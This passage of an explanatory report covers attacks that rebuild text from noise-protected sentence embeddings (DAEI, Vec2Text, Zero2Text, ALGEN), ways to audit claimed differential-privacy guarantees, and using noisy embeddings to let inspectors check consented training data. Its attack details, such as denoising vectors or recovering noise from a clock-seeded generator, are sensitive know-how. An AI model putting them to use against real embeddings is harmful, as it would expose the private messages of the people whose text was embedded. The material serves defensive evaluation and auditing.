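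The same σ added more noise relative to vector length on GTR-base than on GTE-base, yet DAEI rebuilt the GTR-base texts better. The noisy GTR-base vectors had an average cosine of 0.92 with the clean ones, which implies that the clean vectors were only about 0.64 long. For GTE-base, the average cosine was 0.97, which implies a length of about 1.

Wang and colleagues also tested GTR-base on five kinds of text that were absent from the training data.

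| Texts | BLEU, clean vectors | BLEU, Vec2Text retrained on noise | BLEU, DAEI | DAEI as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts to a chatbot | 0.811 | 0.213 | 0.722 | 89% |
| Python code tasks | 0.673 | 0.193 | 0.508 | 75% |
| Medical exam questions | 0.669 | 0.174 | 0.487 | 73% |
| Climate claims | 0.535 | 0.138 | 0.349 | 65% |
| News articles | 0.102 | 0.053 | 0.079 | 77% |

DAEI did as well on medical questions as on familiar text, although it had never trained on a medical collection. It did badly on news, but so did the attack on clean vectors. DAEI kept about the same share of the clean score on news as on medical questions, so the noise added little protection for the news items. Wang and colleagues attribute the low news scores to length, because the news items average about 61 tokens and the other texts 22 to 30.

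A defender would gain little by drawing a different σ for each vector from a range such as 0.005 to 0.015. Wang and colleagues trained DAEI only at σ = 0.01, but when they tested it on GTR-base at other levels, BLEU was 0.493 at σ = 0.005, 0.463 at 0.015 and 0.397 at 0.02. An attacker who trained at σ = 0.02 would presumably do better than 0.397 there.

### Limits of the evidence

All the scores are for texts of at most 32 tokens, and companies usually embed longer passages. The results don't show that DAEI could rebuild a page of text from a noisy vector. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many texts were recovered exactly or how many names were recovered, so even with an F1 of 0.77, many of the reconstructed texts may be missing the sensitive word.

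DAEI needs query access to the noisy embedding service, and Wang and colleagues trained it on about 7 million texts. These came from search queries, web passages and Yahoo Answers, which anyone can get, but the attacker must also pay to embed them and train the models. The attack would be much harder to carry out if the service limited each customer to a few thousand queries.

In other respects, the results probably understate the danger. The clean attack scored a BLEU of only 0.625, far below Vec2Text's best results on short texts. This is probably partly because Wang and colleagues trained on texts of up to 128 tokens and tested on texts of 32, and Seputis and colleagues found that Vec2Text does poorly at lengths it was not trained for. A better generator would raise the highest score DAEI could reach. GTR-base and GTE-base are also public, so an attacker who had identified the model could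 run it themselves. They would then have clean vectors for every training text and every guess, so they would not need Stein's formula or face the second round of noise.

DAEI is a few months old, and as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published a reply, a reproduction or a defence tested against it. It isn't the only evidence that noise can be filtered, though, because some attacks with no denoiser also tolerate noise.

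### Attacks that tolerate noise without a denoiser

ZSInvert searches for text whose embedding is close to the stolen vector. Before DAEI, it was the main inversion attack shown to work on noisy sentence embeddings. Wang and colleagues tested it on GTR-base at σ = 0.01. The embeddings of its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with those of the original texts, slightly above the 0.83 of the retrained Vec2Text. But its F1 was 0.15, compared with 0.58 for Vec2Text, and its BLEU was 0.013.

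ZSInvert searches for text whose embedding is close to the target, even if that text isn't sensible, whereas Vec2Text's generator has learned what people write. Noise makes closeness an even poorer guide, because the target no longer exactly matches the embedding of any real text. Once the search has found the right subject, part of any further gain in cosine similarity comes from matching the noise.

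ZSInvert recovers few exact words even from clean vectors but still reveals the gist, so these scores don't show that the noise hid the subject of the texts. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the gist survived the noise.

Zero2Text also searches, but a language model proposes its words and influences the final choice. Kim and colleagues tested it on medical abstracts embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, after adding Laplace noise to the stolen vectors. They report the noise as ε divided by the number of coordinates, from 0.25 to 4, which corresponds to an ε between 384 and 6,144 for vectors of length 1 with 1,536 coordinates. The table also gives their results for ALGEN, the attack that converts vectors by linear regression.

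| ε | Length of noise | ROUGE-L, Zero2Text | ROUGE-L, ALGEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 0 | 0.256 | 0.142 |
| 6,144 | 0.25 | 0.251 | 0.137 |
| 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.125 |
| 1,536 | 1 | 0.229 | 0.112 |
| 768 | 2 | 0.193 | 0.106 |
| 384 | 4 | 0.138 | 0.096 |

Zero2Text kept 89% of its score when the noise was as long as the embedding. With noise four times that length, it scored about as well as ALGEN does on clean vectors. The results were nearly identical under the Purkayastha mechanism, which changes only a vector's direction. Zero2Text tolerates the noise for much the same reason BeamClean does on token vectors. The language model narrows the candidates to a limited set of plausible words, and little of the noise lies along the line between any two candidates. However, the attacker had an easier task than DAEI's because the noise was added only to the stolen vector and not to the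 replies to the attacker's queries.

Kim and colleagues didn't measure utility at any of these settings, but experiments by Tsai and colleagues give a rough idea of the loss. If their noise was about as long as the embedding when the similarity score fell from 74 to 61, a defender could lose a noticeable part of the vectors' usefulness and still reduce Zero2Text's score by only a tenth. This compares different embedding models, so the real tradeoff could be somewhat better or worse. Even ε = 384 offers no meaningful guarantee, since it lets the odds between two texts 0.63 apart shift by a factor of about e²⁴².

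Chen and colleagues tested ALGEN at far smaller values of ε, from 1 to 12. Its ROUGE-L fell to between 0.11 and 0.13 on every embedding model. It scores 0.12 on random vectors, so it recovered nothing. Chen and colleagues stress that the attack still scored more than 25% of what it scores on unprotected vectors, but it would score about as much on random vectors.

They also report that classifiers kept nearly all their accuracy at ε = 12, which would make this an almost perfect defence. The claim is hard to believe, because at ε = 12, Laplace noise on a vector of length 1 with 1,536 numbers is 128 times as long as the vector. In the same paper, Gaussian noise only 39 times as long as the vector left a classifier with 30.5% accuracy on a three-way choice, no better than guessing. The accuracy test at ε = 12 probably applied the noise differently.

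### What would stop a denoiser, and what it costs

Denoising is post-processing, so it can't weaken a guarantee that the noise provides. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) relies on the same rule in noting that the text it generates from noisy embeddings inherits their privacy guarantee. DAEI succeeds because noise at σ = 0.01 provides no useful guarantee, and a useful one would require noise hundreds of times as large.

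Without a proof of privacy, a defender can add more noise and measure what attackers still recover. Chen and colleagues showed that this also makes the embeddings less useful. They added Gaussian noise to embeddings from OpenAI's ada-002, attacked them with ALGEN, and trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| σ | Length of noise | ROUGE-L, ALGEN | Classifier accuracy |
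|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 74.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.21 | 49.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.19 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 1 | 39 | 0.12 | 30.5% |

Noise at σ = 0.01, which removed most of Vec2Text's BLEU, lowered ALGEN's ROUGE-L by about 7%. ALGEN never compares a noisy guess with a noisy target, and its regression averages the noise over a thousand leaked pairs. By σ = 0.05, the attack had lost about two-thirds of its advantage over random vectors, and the classifier had lost about three-fifths of its advantage over guessing. The classifier's accuracies are rough, since on vectors from another model it scored 63% without noise and 69% at σ = 0.01. But no noise level stopped the attack and left the classifier intact. Search may tolerate more noise than classification, particularly if the service adds none to the queries, but the queries may be as private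 as the documents.

Hiding the noise distribution from the attacker has fewer drawbacks but protects less. An attacker can measure σ, and DAEI tolerates a wrong value. Changing the shape of the noise may not help either. Stein's formula assumes Gaussian noise, but in hundreds of dimensions multivariate Laplace noise is almost indistinguishable from Gaussian noise of the same length. If the defender stretches the noise in some directions, the attacker can measure that too, with more repeated queries.

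A service could protect against repeated queries by deriving the noise from the text with a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same noisy vector. But if all users shared the key, an attacker could confirm a guess by embedding it through the service and checking for an exact match with the stolen vector. The noise was meant to prevent this check. Separate keys for each customer would block it but make vectors slightly harder to compare across customers.

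Blocking all outside queries is the most reliable kind of secrecy, because it deprives DAEI of its training pairs. A service that embeds text for the public can't do this, and blocking queries doesn't help if the embedding model is public, because attackers can then add noise themselves.

TextCrafter depends on this kind of secrecy. Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker can compute clean embeddings but can't access the network that alters them. An attacker who could send texts through that network could train a generator on the texts and their altered embeddings, without seeing inside the network. Nobody has shown how well that would work. TextCrafter's changes depend on the embedding, so Stein's formula doesn't apply, and an attacker would have to rely on something like DAEI's third stage, which learns directly from errors in the text.

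Noise that depends on the input is harder to model, and it can preserve more of what a particular user needs. *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings of Text with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2026) proposes training a network to learn a distribution of embeddings suited to a task, then releasing a random sample from it. The defender has to train a network for each task, and there is little reason to expect the vectors to work as well for other tasks.

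Varying the amount of noise between texts can also leak information. Suppose a defender uses σ = 0.1 for medical texts and σ = 0.01 for everything else. In 768 dimensions, a vector of length 1 grows to about 2.9 if it is medical and 1.04 if it isn't, so anyone can pick out the medical vectors without decoding any text. Rescaling every vector to length 1 would hide that difference, but the medical ones would still stand out because they resemble nothing else in the collection.

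### Testing noise against attackers who expect it

In Wang and colleagues' GTR-base results, the measured effect of the same noise depends heavily on the attack. Noise with σ = 0.01 cuts the BLEU score by 78% for Vec2Text trained on clean vectors, 69% for Vec2Text retrained on noisy vectors, and 22% for DAEI. A company could reasonably call the second test adaptive, since the attacker knew about the noise and trained on it, but Vec2Text's design is still vulnerable to noise.

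The same doubt applies to the 19% of names that SPARSE leaked at ε = 10, because none of the attackers in that test had a denoiser. Tsai and colleagues warn that their method could give a "false sense of security" to people who don't understand its limits.

Tsai and colleagues also built a version of SPARSE with full access to the attack model, which puts most noise on the coordinates the attack relies on. At ε = 10 it leaked 12% of the names and kept slightly more utility. They treat this as an upper limit on what SPARSE could achieve, but they measured it only against the kind of attack it was built to resist. An attacker with a different model may rely on other coordinates. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025), a paper on face embeddings, states the better standard that a defence should defeat all feasible attacks.

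Adapting an attack to the noise doesn't always help much. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) tested noise on embeddings of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. The attacker tried to tell from each vector whether the person was asleep or awake. One version of the attack used the value of σ to shrink each coordinate according to how much of its variation was likely to be noise. It beat the ordinary version at every noise level, but by at most 1.8 percentage points (81.7% against 79.9%). The ordinary attack already succeeded despite the noise, and it only had to detect one fact. A denoiser helps far more with rebuilding a sentence, which takes many more decisions.

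## How an outsider could check a claim of embedding privacy

A publisher can't show that its noise works by listing attacks that failed, because a different attack might succeed. If a publisher describes its embeddings as "private with ε = 10", an outsider first has to find out what the number refers to, and then check whether the program provides that level of privacy.

### What the number leaves out

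Because metric privacy sets ε per unit of distance, the publisher has to name the embedding model, the distance and any rescaling of the vectors. The auditor also needs to know what counts as one protected item. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a 2023 draft for NIST, Near and Darais argue that this unit is in many ways more important than ε. They imagine a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. A guarantee for each purchase hides whether that customer bought one latte more or fewer, but an observer may still be able to tell whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Only a guarantee for each customer hides that. Similarly, a guarantee for each message may not hide that someone wrote to a helpline every week for a year.

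The auditor should also ask whether a service draws fresh noise each time it releases the same embedding, because an attacker can average that noise away. Arcolezi and Gambs (2023), in *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, point out that Google's and Microsoft's systems for collecting usage data from Chrome and Windows 10 store and reuse a noisy answer, whereas Apple's did not.

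If the noise is Gaussian, the publisher should give σ as well as ε and δ. In an example by Near and Darais, the same noise has an ε of 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰, so a publisher can report a smaller ε by choosing a larger δ, without changing the noise.

### A disclosure sheet for an invented dataset

Suppose a debt-advice charity releases the embeddings of its clients' messages and says they are private with ε = 10. A usable disclosure might look like this.

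| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | 20,000 messages from 4,000 clients, at most 12 from each |
| Embedding model | name and version of a public model; one vector of 768 numbers per message, scaled to length 1 before the noise |
| Guarantee | metric privacy, δ = 0 |
| Distance | Euclidean, between clean vectors; never more than 2 |
| ε | 10 per unit of distance |
| Unit protected | one message |
| Noise | multivariate Laplace, average length 76.8; secure random numbers from the operating system; public code |
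| Fresh or stored | one draw per message; every user gets the same noisy vector |
| Releases | one so far; another, with fresh noise, next year |
| Other data from the same messages | exact monthly counts by topic |

From these entries anyone can work out how much the release may reveal.

| What the attacker wants to know | Largest possible shift in the odds |
|---|---|
| Which of two messages 0.63 apart a client wrote | about 550 |
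| Which of any two messages a client wrote | e²⁰, about 485 million |
| Which of two sets of 12 messages a client wrote | e²⁴⁰ |
| The same, after next year's release | e⁴⁸⁰ |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker would do much worse. With noise 77 times as long as the vector, the attacker would choose correctly between the two messages 0.63 apart only about 55% of the time. But the noise protects a whole correspondence less well. If each of a client's 12 messages were at a distance of 1 from its alternative, the attacker could tell the two sets apart 73% of the time, and 81% after the second release.

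An outsider can also use the sheet to spot a claim that can't be true. Noise this long adds an error of about 2.8 to every cosine, which makes it impossible to search for single messages. An average over all 20,000 would still be accurate to about 0.02 in any direction. If the charity demonstrates a working search engine, either the noise is weaker than stated or the vectors were longer than 1 when the program added it. Multiplying every vector by 77 before adding the noise would raise the first limit in the table to about e⁴⁸⁵.

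### What NIST's guidelines offer

The entry "one message" is hard to interpret when a message describes someone other than its writer. Near and Darais ask whose privacy is violated when such an email is published. A client of the charity might write about her brother's gambling, and even a guarantee that covered everything she wrote wouldn't cover what the brother's wife told the charity about him. Near and Darais warn that defining the unit for text, pictures and video can be difficult or impossible, and that research on differential privacy has not focused on such data.

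They offer even less on metric privacy, which is missing from their table of variants. Their rule of thumb is that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, while protection is less certain at the values up to 20 that many organisations use. That rule applies to ordinary differential privacy, under which the charity's release has an ε of 20 for each message and 240 for each client.

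Near and Darais's breakdown of a claim is still useful for text. They arrange a guarantee's parts in a pyramid, with ε at the top, the unit of privacy below it, and then the correctness of the algorithm, security, trust and data collection. Each part depends on those beneath it, so a breach that exposes the raw messages makes the noise irrelevant. They also list common mistakes, called "privacy hazards", which an auditor can use as a checklist. One of them applies to the charity's monthly counts, because noise on the vectors does not protect exact figures released from the same messages.

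The final version by Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) keeps the draft's title, pyramid and hazards. It is guidance, not a standard that a product can pass. The draft was written in the hope that it would lead to certification, which would help people who can't judge the mathematics themselves. NIST still described a lack of standards as an obstacle to using differential privacy when it announced the final version in March 2025.

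### Checking the proof and the code

A reviewer who reads the proof can find errors that no user would notice. *ADePT* (Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy, 2021) presents a program that rewrites sentences and a proof that the program satisfies differential privacy. The program turns a sentence into a vector, shortens the vector to length C if it is longer, adds Laplace noise to each coordinate, and uses a second network to write a new sentence from the result.

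*When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) showed that the proof was wrong. Separate Laplace noise on each coordinate must be scaled to the largest possible Manhattan distance between two vectors, but the proof used 2C, the largest Euclidean distance. Habernal's counterexample uses the vectors (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3). Both are shorter than C, so the program leaves them unchanged, but the Manhattan distance between them is 8C/3, which is more than 2C.

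With n coordinates, the largest distance is 2C√n. The ADePT paper did not give n, but for typical values between 32 and 1,024, the true maximum is about 6 to 32 times the one in the proof. Habernal also simulated 10,000 random vectors and found that at 32 coordinates almost every pair exceeded the proof's limit.

Habernal concluded that ADePT is not differentially private. More exactly, its actual ε is √n times the one it states, where n is the number of coordinates in the vector. With 1,024 coordinates, a claimed ε of 1 is actually 32, which lets the odds shift by a factor of about 80 trillion instead of 2.7. The error is simple to fix, but the fix requires much more noise or much shorter vectors, so the published results on the quality of the rewritten text no longer support the method. The error had passed peer review, and Habernal advised authors to set out such guarantees in full so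 that others can check them.

An outsider should check the code as well as the proof, because a correct proof doesn't help if the code doesn't follow it. For example, a small amount of noise can be lost when a program adds it to a very large number. Near and Darais recommend well-tested libraries over custom code.

### Looking at the noise directly

If the embedding model is public, an auditor can measure the noise by sending the charity 100 messages of their own and asking, after publication, which released vectors came from those messages. The auditor then embeds the same messages and subtracts these clean vectors from the released ones, which leaves only the noise. At ε = 10, the noise vectors should have an average length of 76.8, and 100 of them are enough to estimate ε to within about 1%. They should also point in unrelated directions, with cosines close to 0. If two noise vectors are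 identical, the program has reused its noise, and anyone could subtract one released vector from the other to get the exact difference between the two clean ones.

This check works only if the charity can't recognise the test messages before publication. Otherwise, it could add proper noise to those messages and less to the rest.

### Estimating ε by counting

When the output is text, or the embedding model is secret, the auditor can't isolate the noise. They can still run the program many times on two chosen inputs and look for a result whose frequency differs between them by more than the claim allows. ADePT's faulty noise could be tested this way, for example with a claim of ε = 1, vectors of 1,024 coordinates, and an auditor who can feed vectors straight into the noise step.

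1. The auditor picks two inputs that are as far apart as the program allows. In one, every coordinate is C/32, and in the other, every coordinate is −C/32.
2. They choose an event that is more likely with the first input. Here, it is that at least 536 of the 1,024 noisy coordinates are positive. The average number is 520 with the first input and 504 with the second.
3. They run the program 10,000 times on each input. The event should occur about 1,650 times with the first and 250 times with the second.
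4. They allow for luck by lowering the first rate and raising the second to the edge of what the counts make plausible. At 99% confidence, this gives 15.6% and 2.94%.
5. They take the logarithm of the ratio. It is ln(5.3) ≈ 1.67.

Under ε = 1, the ratio could not exceed about 2.7, so the claim is false. In step 2, the auditor has to choose the event using separate runs. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) forbids reusing those runs for the final count, because an event that looked good by chance would inflate the estimate.

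The result, 1.67, is far below the true value of 32. An output that shifted the odds by e³² would need the noise to push all 1,024 coordinates the same way, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Counting can only give a lower bound, so *Practical Auditing* treats a failure to find a violation as inconclusive, not as proof of privacy.

The number of runs also limits what an audit can show. Arcolezi and Gambs calculate that with 10,000 runs on each input, even an attacker who never makes a mistake can't demonstrate an ε above 7.42. A million runs raise that maximum to about 12. By the same formula, it would take nearly three billion runs on each input to disprove the charity's limit of e²⁰ for two messages at the maximum distance. At the speed that Tsai and colleagues measured for Laplace noise, a computer could finish those runs in under three days, but not if each run needs a large language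 model.

For metric privacy, the auditor should therefore choose two messages that are close together, because the limit depends on their distance. Two messages 0.1 apart have a limit of e¹ at ε = 10. If the charity's program mistakenly added noise with σ = 0.01, the two would be ten standard deviations apart. After ten thousand runs on each, the auditor would find that the exponent is at least 7.42, far above the 1 that the charity claims.

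Most published audits concern other kinds of privacy. Arcolezi and Gambs tested eight standard methods of collecting statistics under local differential privacy, all at ε = 2. Only the simplest had an estimated ε close to 2, and the lowest estimate was about a quarter of the claimed value. They suggest that either the attacks were too weak or the methods protect people better than the proofs guarantee. Their tool also found a bug in a Python package, whose measured ε was higher than the theoretical limit. A newer test in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) catches faulty programs with far fewer samples than an earlier tool, which needed hundreds of thousands for some of them.

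Quicker ways of estimating ε can be badly wrong. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026), a study of face images, tried four ways of turning the separation between two groups of embeddings into an ε. The tests included a program that gave the same output for everyone, so its true ε was zero. One method often returned infinity. That can happen when a small sample contains no false matches and the method divides by zero, which is why the fourth step above matters.

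Rewritten text has no coordinates to count, so auditing it requires a different method. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, the attacker gets a rewritten text and has to pick the original from a short list of candidates. One version of the attacker is a language model that compares the wording, and the other picks the candidate whose embedding is nearest. The candidates are deliberately unlike each other, which makes the original easier to spot and so reveals more leakage. The estimate uses only correct guesses, which reduces the number of runs needed.

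The six methods in that study leaked very different amounts at the same stated ε. One test text, a review, began "I've only used it once and it helped!" and begged readers not to share the writer's name. At ε = 1,000, one method returned the whole text almost unchanged, including the plea, while another produced only "I have used it."

### Turning an attack into evidence about ε

An auditor can test a claimed value of ε by planting random secrets in messages and counting how many an attacker recovers from the noisy vectors. Suppose the auditor writes 10,000 messages that are identical except for a name, drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Blind guessing would get about 10 names right. If the publisher guarantees that the odds between any two of these messages shift by a factor of at most e (ε = 1), the reconstruction bound allows about 27. If the attacker recovers 500, the auditor can conclude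 with 99% confidence that the true ε is at least 3.8, which disproves the claim. A BLEU score can't confirm or refute a value of ε, because nobody knows how well the attacker would have scored without the vector.

A recovery score of 12 is weak evidence that the noise protects the text, because the attack may simply be poor. At σ = 0.01, a tester who had Vec2Text but not DAEI would have reported good protection.

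### Proving that the noise was added

A review of the code shows what the program would do, but not that the charity ran it on the messages it released. Secure hardware can provide some of the missing evidence by running the program in a sealed part of the processor, called an enclave, and signing a statement that identifies the program. An auditor can compare that statement with the published code. Near and Darais describe enclaves as much faster than cryptographic methods but still under development in late 2023. By then, researchers had found ways to extract sensitive data from several of them.

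Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip maker. With a zero-knowledge proof, the charity could convince an auditor that it computed the released vectors by the stated steps, without revealing the clean ones. With secure multi-party computation, several organisations could add the noise jointly without any of them seeing the messages. Near and Darais report that secure computation is usually several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing, and that nobody had yet combined it with differential privacy in a large deployment.

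For a release like the charity's, running the embedding model under secure computation would take far longer than adding the noise. Adding noise to 20,000 vectors takes about 0.8 seconds at the speed Tsai and colleagues measured, so it would take a little over two hours even if secure computation were ten thousand times slower. But if the secure computation left out the embedding model, the auditor would know only that the charity added noise to some vectors, not that the vectors came from the messages.

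If the charity alone picks the random numbers that generate the noise, it can pick ones that give almost no noise, but if the auditor picks them, the auditor can subtract the noise. A standard solution is for the charity to choose a secret random string and make a cryptographic commitment to it, so that it can't change the string later. The auditor then supplies a second string, and the program combines the two. This prevents the charity from controlling the noise and the auditor from reproducing it.

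Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that the publisher ran the stated steps, so it can't detect a flaw in the steps themselves. For example, an enclave would have run ADePT's faulty noise step exactly as written and signed the result.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Publishing the method, the embedding model and ε doesn't weaken a metric privacy guarantee, but an attacker who can reproduce the random numbers can remove the noise. Suppose the charity's program seeds its random number generator with the clock time in whole seconds. An attacker who knows the year has about 31.5 million possible seeds. For each one, they can regenerate the noise for the first vector and subtract it. A wrong seed leaves a vector about 109 long and the right one leaves a vector of length 1, so the right one is unmistakable. The search would take about 20 minutes and expose every clean vector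 in the release.

Counting outputs would not reveal this fault, because the noise looks random to anyone who doesn't have the starting point. A reviewer reading the code would spot it quickly. Publishing the code also shows attackers the mistake, so the charity should have the code reviewed before releasing any vectors, which it can't take back.

Publishing the details of a defence does more harm when its noise has no useful guarantee. Revealing σ makes little difference, since attackers can measure it, but a defence like TextCrafter depends on keeping its network secret. The defender could let a few testers use the network in confidence, but everyone else would have to trust the testers. The people whose text it protects would also be relying on nobody ever leaking the network.

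Testers must also decide whether to publish their attacks, because a trained inversion model is useful to thieves as well as to auditors. But withholding material makes their results harder to check. Morris and colleagues released no scripts for most of their Vec2Text experiments, so Seputis and colleagues had to infer the settings from output files. A tester could publish the code, the test texts and the scores, and share the trained attack only with other testers on request.

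## Using noisy embeddings to open consented training data to inspection

Volunteers could agree to let a developer train an AI model on their writing and to let an outside inspector, such as a regulator or independent auditor, examine that writing as noisy embeddings instead of text. There seems to be no published trial of this arrangement, but the earlier measurements of noise and a few calculations show which questions an inspector could answer with it.

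### From a contributor to an inspector

The process has five steps:

1. A person agrees that a developer may train on certain texts, such as her messages to a debt-advice charity, and agrees separately to the inspection.
2. A program embeds each text and adds noise. It runs either on her own device or at a custodian, an organisation that looks after the data for the contributors.
3. The developer trains the model.
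4. The inspector receives the noisy vectors, the name of the embedding model and the value of σ.
5. The inspector looks for answers to a fixed list of questions and publishes them.

The order of steps 2 and 3 determines whether the developer trains on the original data or the noisy data. If the developer trains on the noisy data, only the contributor needs the text. The model can't memorise anything that the noise removed, because training is post-processing, and the inspector sees exactly the data that the developer used. But a language model learns from sequences of words, so it can't learn from one vector per message. Contributors would have to send altered words or noisy token vectors, and noise strong enough to protect words garbles the sentences. Training on noisy data suits small classifiers, such as those that Du and colleagues trained on noisy sentence embeddings.

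In the other design, the developer trains on the original text and only the inspector gets noisy vectors, so the noise doesn't affect the model's quality. The noise protects contributors only from the inspector and from anyone who steals the inspector's copy. The developer still has the contributors' words, and the model may repeat some of them. This design is the only practical one for a language model, and the calculations below are based on it.

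Adding the noise on the contributor's device has little benefit here because the developer receives the text anyway. A custodian can keep the consent records and check the noise. It can also count things in the clean text, which answers most of the inspector's questions better.

### What an inspector could learn at each noise level

There is a limit to how much any attack can get from a noisy vector. By Claude Shannon's formula for noisy channels, a vector of length 1 with n numbers carries on average at most

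(n/2) × log₂(1 + 1/(nσ²))

bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Shannon also estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, so a sentence of 100 letters holds roughly 100 bits. With 768 numbers, the limit is 1,460 bits at σ = 0.01 and 68 bits at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.1, then, no attack can rebuild typical sentences of that length word for word, but 68 bits are more than enough to give away a name and a diagnosis.

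The table applies this to a million messages, each embedded as 768 numbers, and assumes that two unrelated messages have a cosine similarity of 0.2. The last row uses the noise from the charity's disclosure sheet, with ε = 10.

| σ | Most information per vector | A given document scores highest among a million | Error in the share of a large topic | Attacker picks the right message from 1,000 candidates |
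|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,460 bits | always | under 0.01 points | always |
| 0.05 | 232 bits | always | 0.02 points | always |
| 0.1 | 68 bits | 99.9% | 0.03 points | always |
| 0.2 | 18 bits | 20% | 0.07 points | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 bits | under 0.1% | 0.2 points | 8% |
| 2.8 | 0.1 bits | almost never | 0.9 points | 0.3% |

The inspector can estimate the mix of topics at every noise level. They use public text to find a direction in the embedding space along which medical texts, for example, score 0.3 higher on average than others, then average the scores of all the noisy vectors. Over a million messages, the noise mostly cancels out. Even at σ = 2.8 it adds an error of only 0.9 percentage points, so the inspector could tell that about 12% of the messages are medical.

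**Share of sensitive material.** Rare material is much harder to measure. If one message in a thousand mentions a mental illness, an error of 0.9 percentage points is nine times the true share. Reducing the error to a quarter of the share would take about 1.4 billion messages. A small mismatch with the inspector's public sample does as much harm as the noise. If ordinary messages in this collection score 0.001 higher than that sample, the estimate rises by a third of a percentage point, more than three times the true share. The inspector also can't tell which messages are sensitive, so can't ask the developer to remove them.

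Developers remove duplicate texts partly because models tend to memorise them. To find them, the inspector has to compare noisy vectors with each other, so the noise from both compounds. At σ = 0.05, two copies of the same message still stand out from unrelated pairs. At σ = 0.1, a threshold low enough to catch half the duplicates would also flag about 2.5 billion unrelated pairs.

An inspector who has a document can check whether it is in the collection by embedding it and looking for a matching vector. This succeeds at σ = 0.1 and usually fails at σ = 0.2. Real collections contain many texts on the same subject, whose embeddings have cosine similarities well above 0.2, so matching would fail at somewhat lower noise than the table suggests.

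An inspector may want to check whether the developer kept a promise not to use a certain patients' forum. With 10,000 of the forum's posts, the inspector can search the collection for all of them. If the developer had used the posts, a threshold strict enough to allow only one false match in the whole search would find about 90 of them at σ = 0.2 and none at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, the inspector could learn that the collection contains messages like those on the forum, but not whether they came from there.

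### Finding a document and confirming a guess

An inspector looking for a document and an attacker checking whether Anna wrote a certain sentence both embed a text and compare it with the noisy vectors. Because they have the same data and do the same calculation, no choice of noise can help one and not the other.

The conflict follows from the definition of metric privacy. Suppose the inspector's test must find a document that is present at least 50% of the time, and falsely match no more than one in a million other messages on average. The ratio of these two probabilities is at least 500,000, so ε·d must be at least ln(500,000) ≈ 13.1. Suppose also that a thief has narrowed a stolen vector down to 1,000 equally likely messages, as far apart as those in the inspector's search. If one of them passes the same test, the thief can be 99.8% sure that it is the right one.

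In practice, the noise hinders the inspector before it hinders the thief, because the inspector has to find one vector among a million, while the thief may only have to match one vector to one of a thousand sentences. At σ = 0.2, the inspector finds the document a fifth of the time, while the thief picks the right sentence 88% of the time.

An inspector can learn more from noisy embeddings than a thief only by having something the thief doesn't. The noise could be derived from the text with a secret key, but the inspector's key would then need as much protection as the text. Noise aimed at chosen concepts, as in the method of Tsai and colleagues, could hide names from the inspector while keeping topics visible. But it leaves the rest of the message clearer, which makes it easier to match a document or confirm a guess.

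The custodian can better answer "did you use my letter?" by giving each contributor a receipt. The custodian adds a long random number to each text, computes a hash (a short fingerprint that nobody can reverse), and publishes one combined hash of the whole collection. A contributor with her text and random number can prove that her letter is in the collection. A thief who guesses the text can't confirm the guess without the number. This doesn't help an inspector search for a document its author never contributed, such as a leaked medical record.

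### Consent and withdrawal

Noise limits what a vector reveals, but it does not show that the contributor consented to its use. In European law, consent must be specific and informed, so agreeing to let a chatbot company train on one's messages doesn't cover a later inspection by someone else. Even embedding the text may need its own justification. In its 2025 guide to systems that look up documents before answering, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*, the DSK (the joint body of the German data protection regulators) asks organisations to check whether embedding still serves the purpose for which they collected the text, because embedding prepares the text for a language model and makes it searchable by meaning. A vector contains no record of that purpose, so the custodian has to keep one separately and link it to the vector.

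Most training text comes from the web, where nobody asked the writers for consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers that consent would most probably not be a workable legal basis for web scraping. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) explain that scrapers have no direct relationship with the people concerned and usually can't find them. Putting a text on a public page is not consent to scraping, and neither is the absence of a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what parts of a website to avoid.

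Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited such signals on 14,000 web domains in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). In one year, restrictions closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and over 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Counting the websites' terms of service, 45% of C4 was restricted. The robots.txt files and the terms often contradicted each other. Website owners also set both, and they may want something different from the people who wrote the posts. The inspection scheme therefore fits only data that people hand over knowingly, which is a small part of what a large language model learns from.

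Those people need to understand what the noise does for them. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) surveyed 2,424 people to study what users expect from differential privacy. People cared about the leaks it prevents, but companies' and agencies' descriptions of it gave them haphazard and sometimes wrong expectations. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, tested ways of explaining ε to 963 people. Explanations that gave the odds of a leak worked better than examples of noisy output or a standard description that left ε out. People who saw the odds were also less willing to share their data when the protection was weaker, so they evidently used the information.

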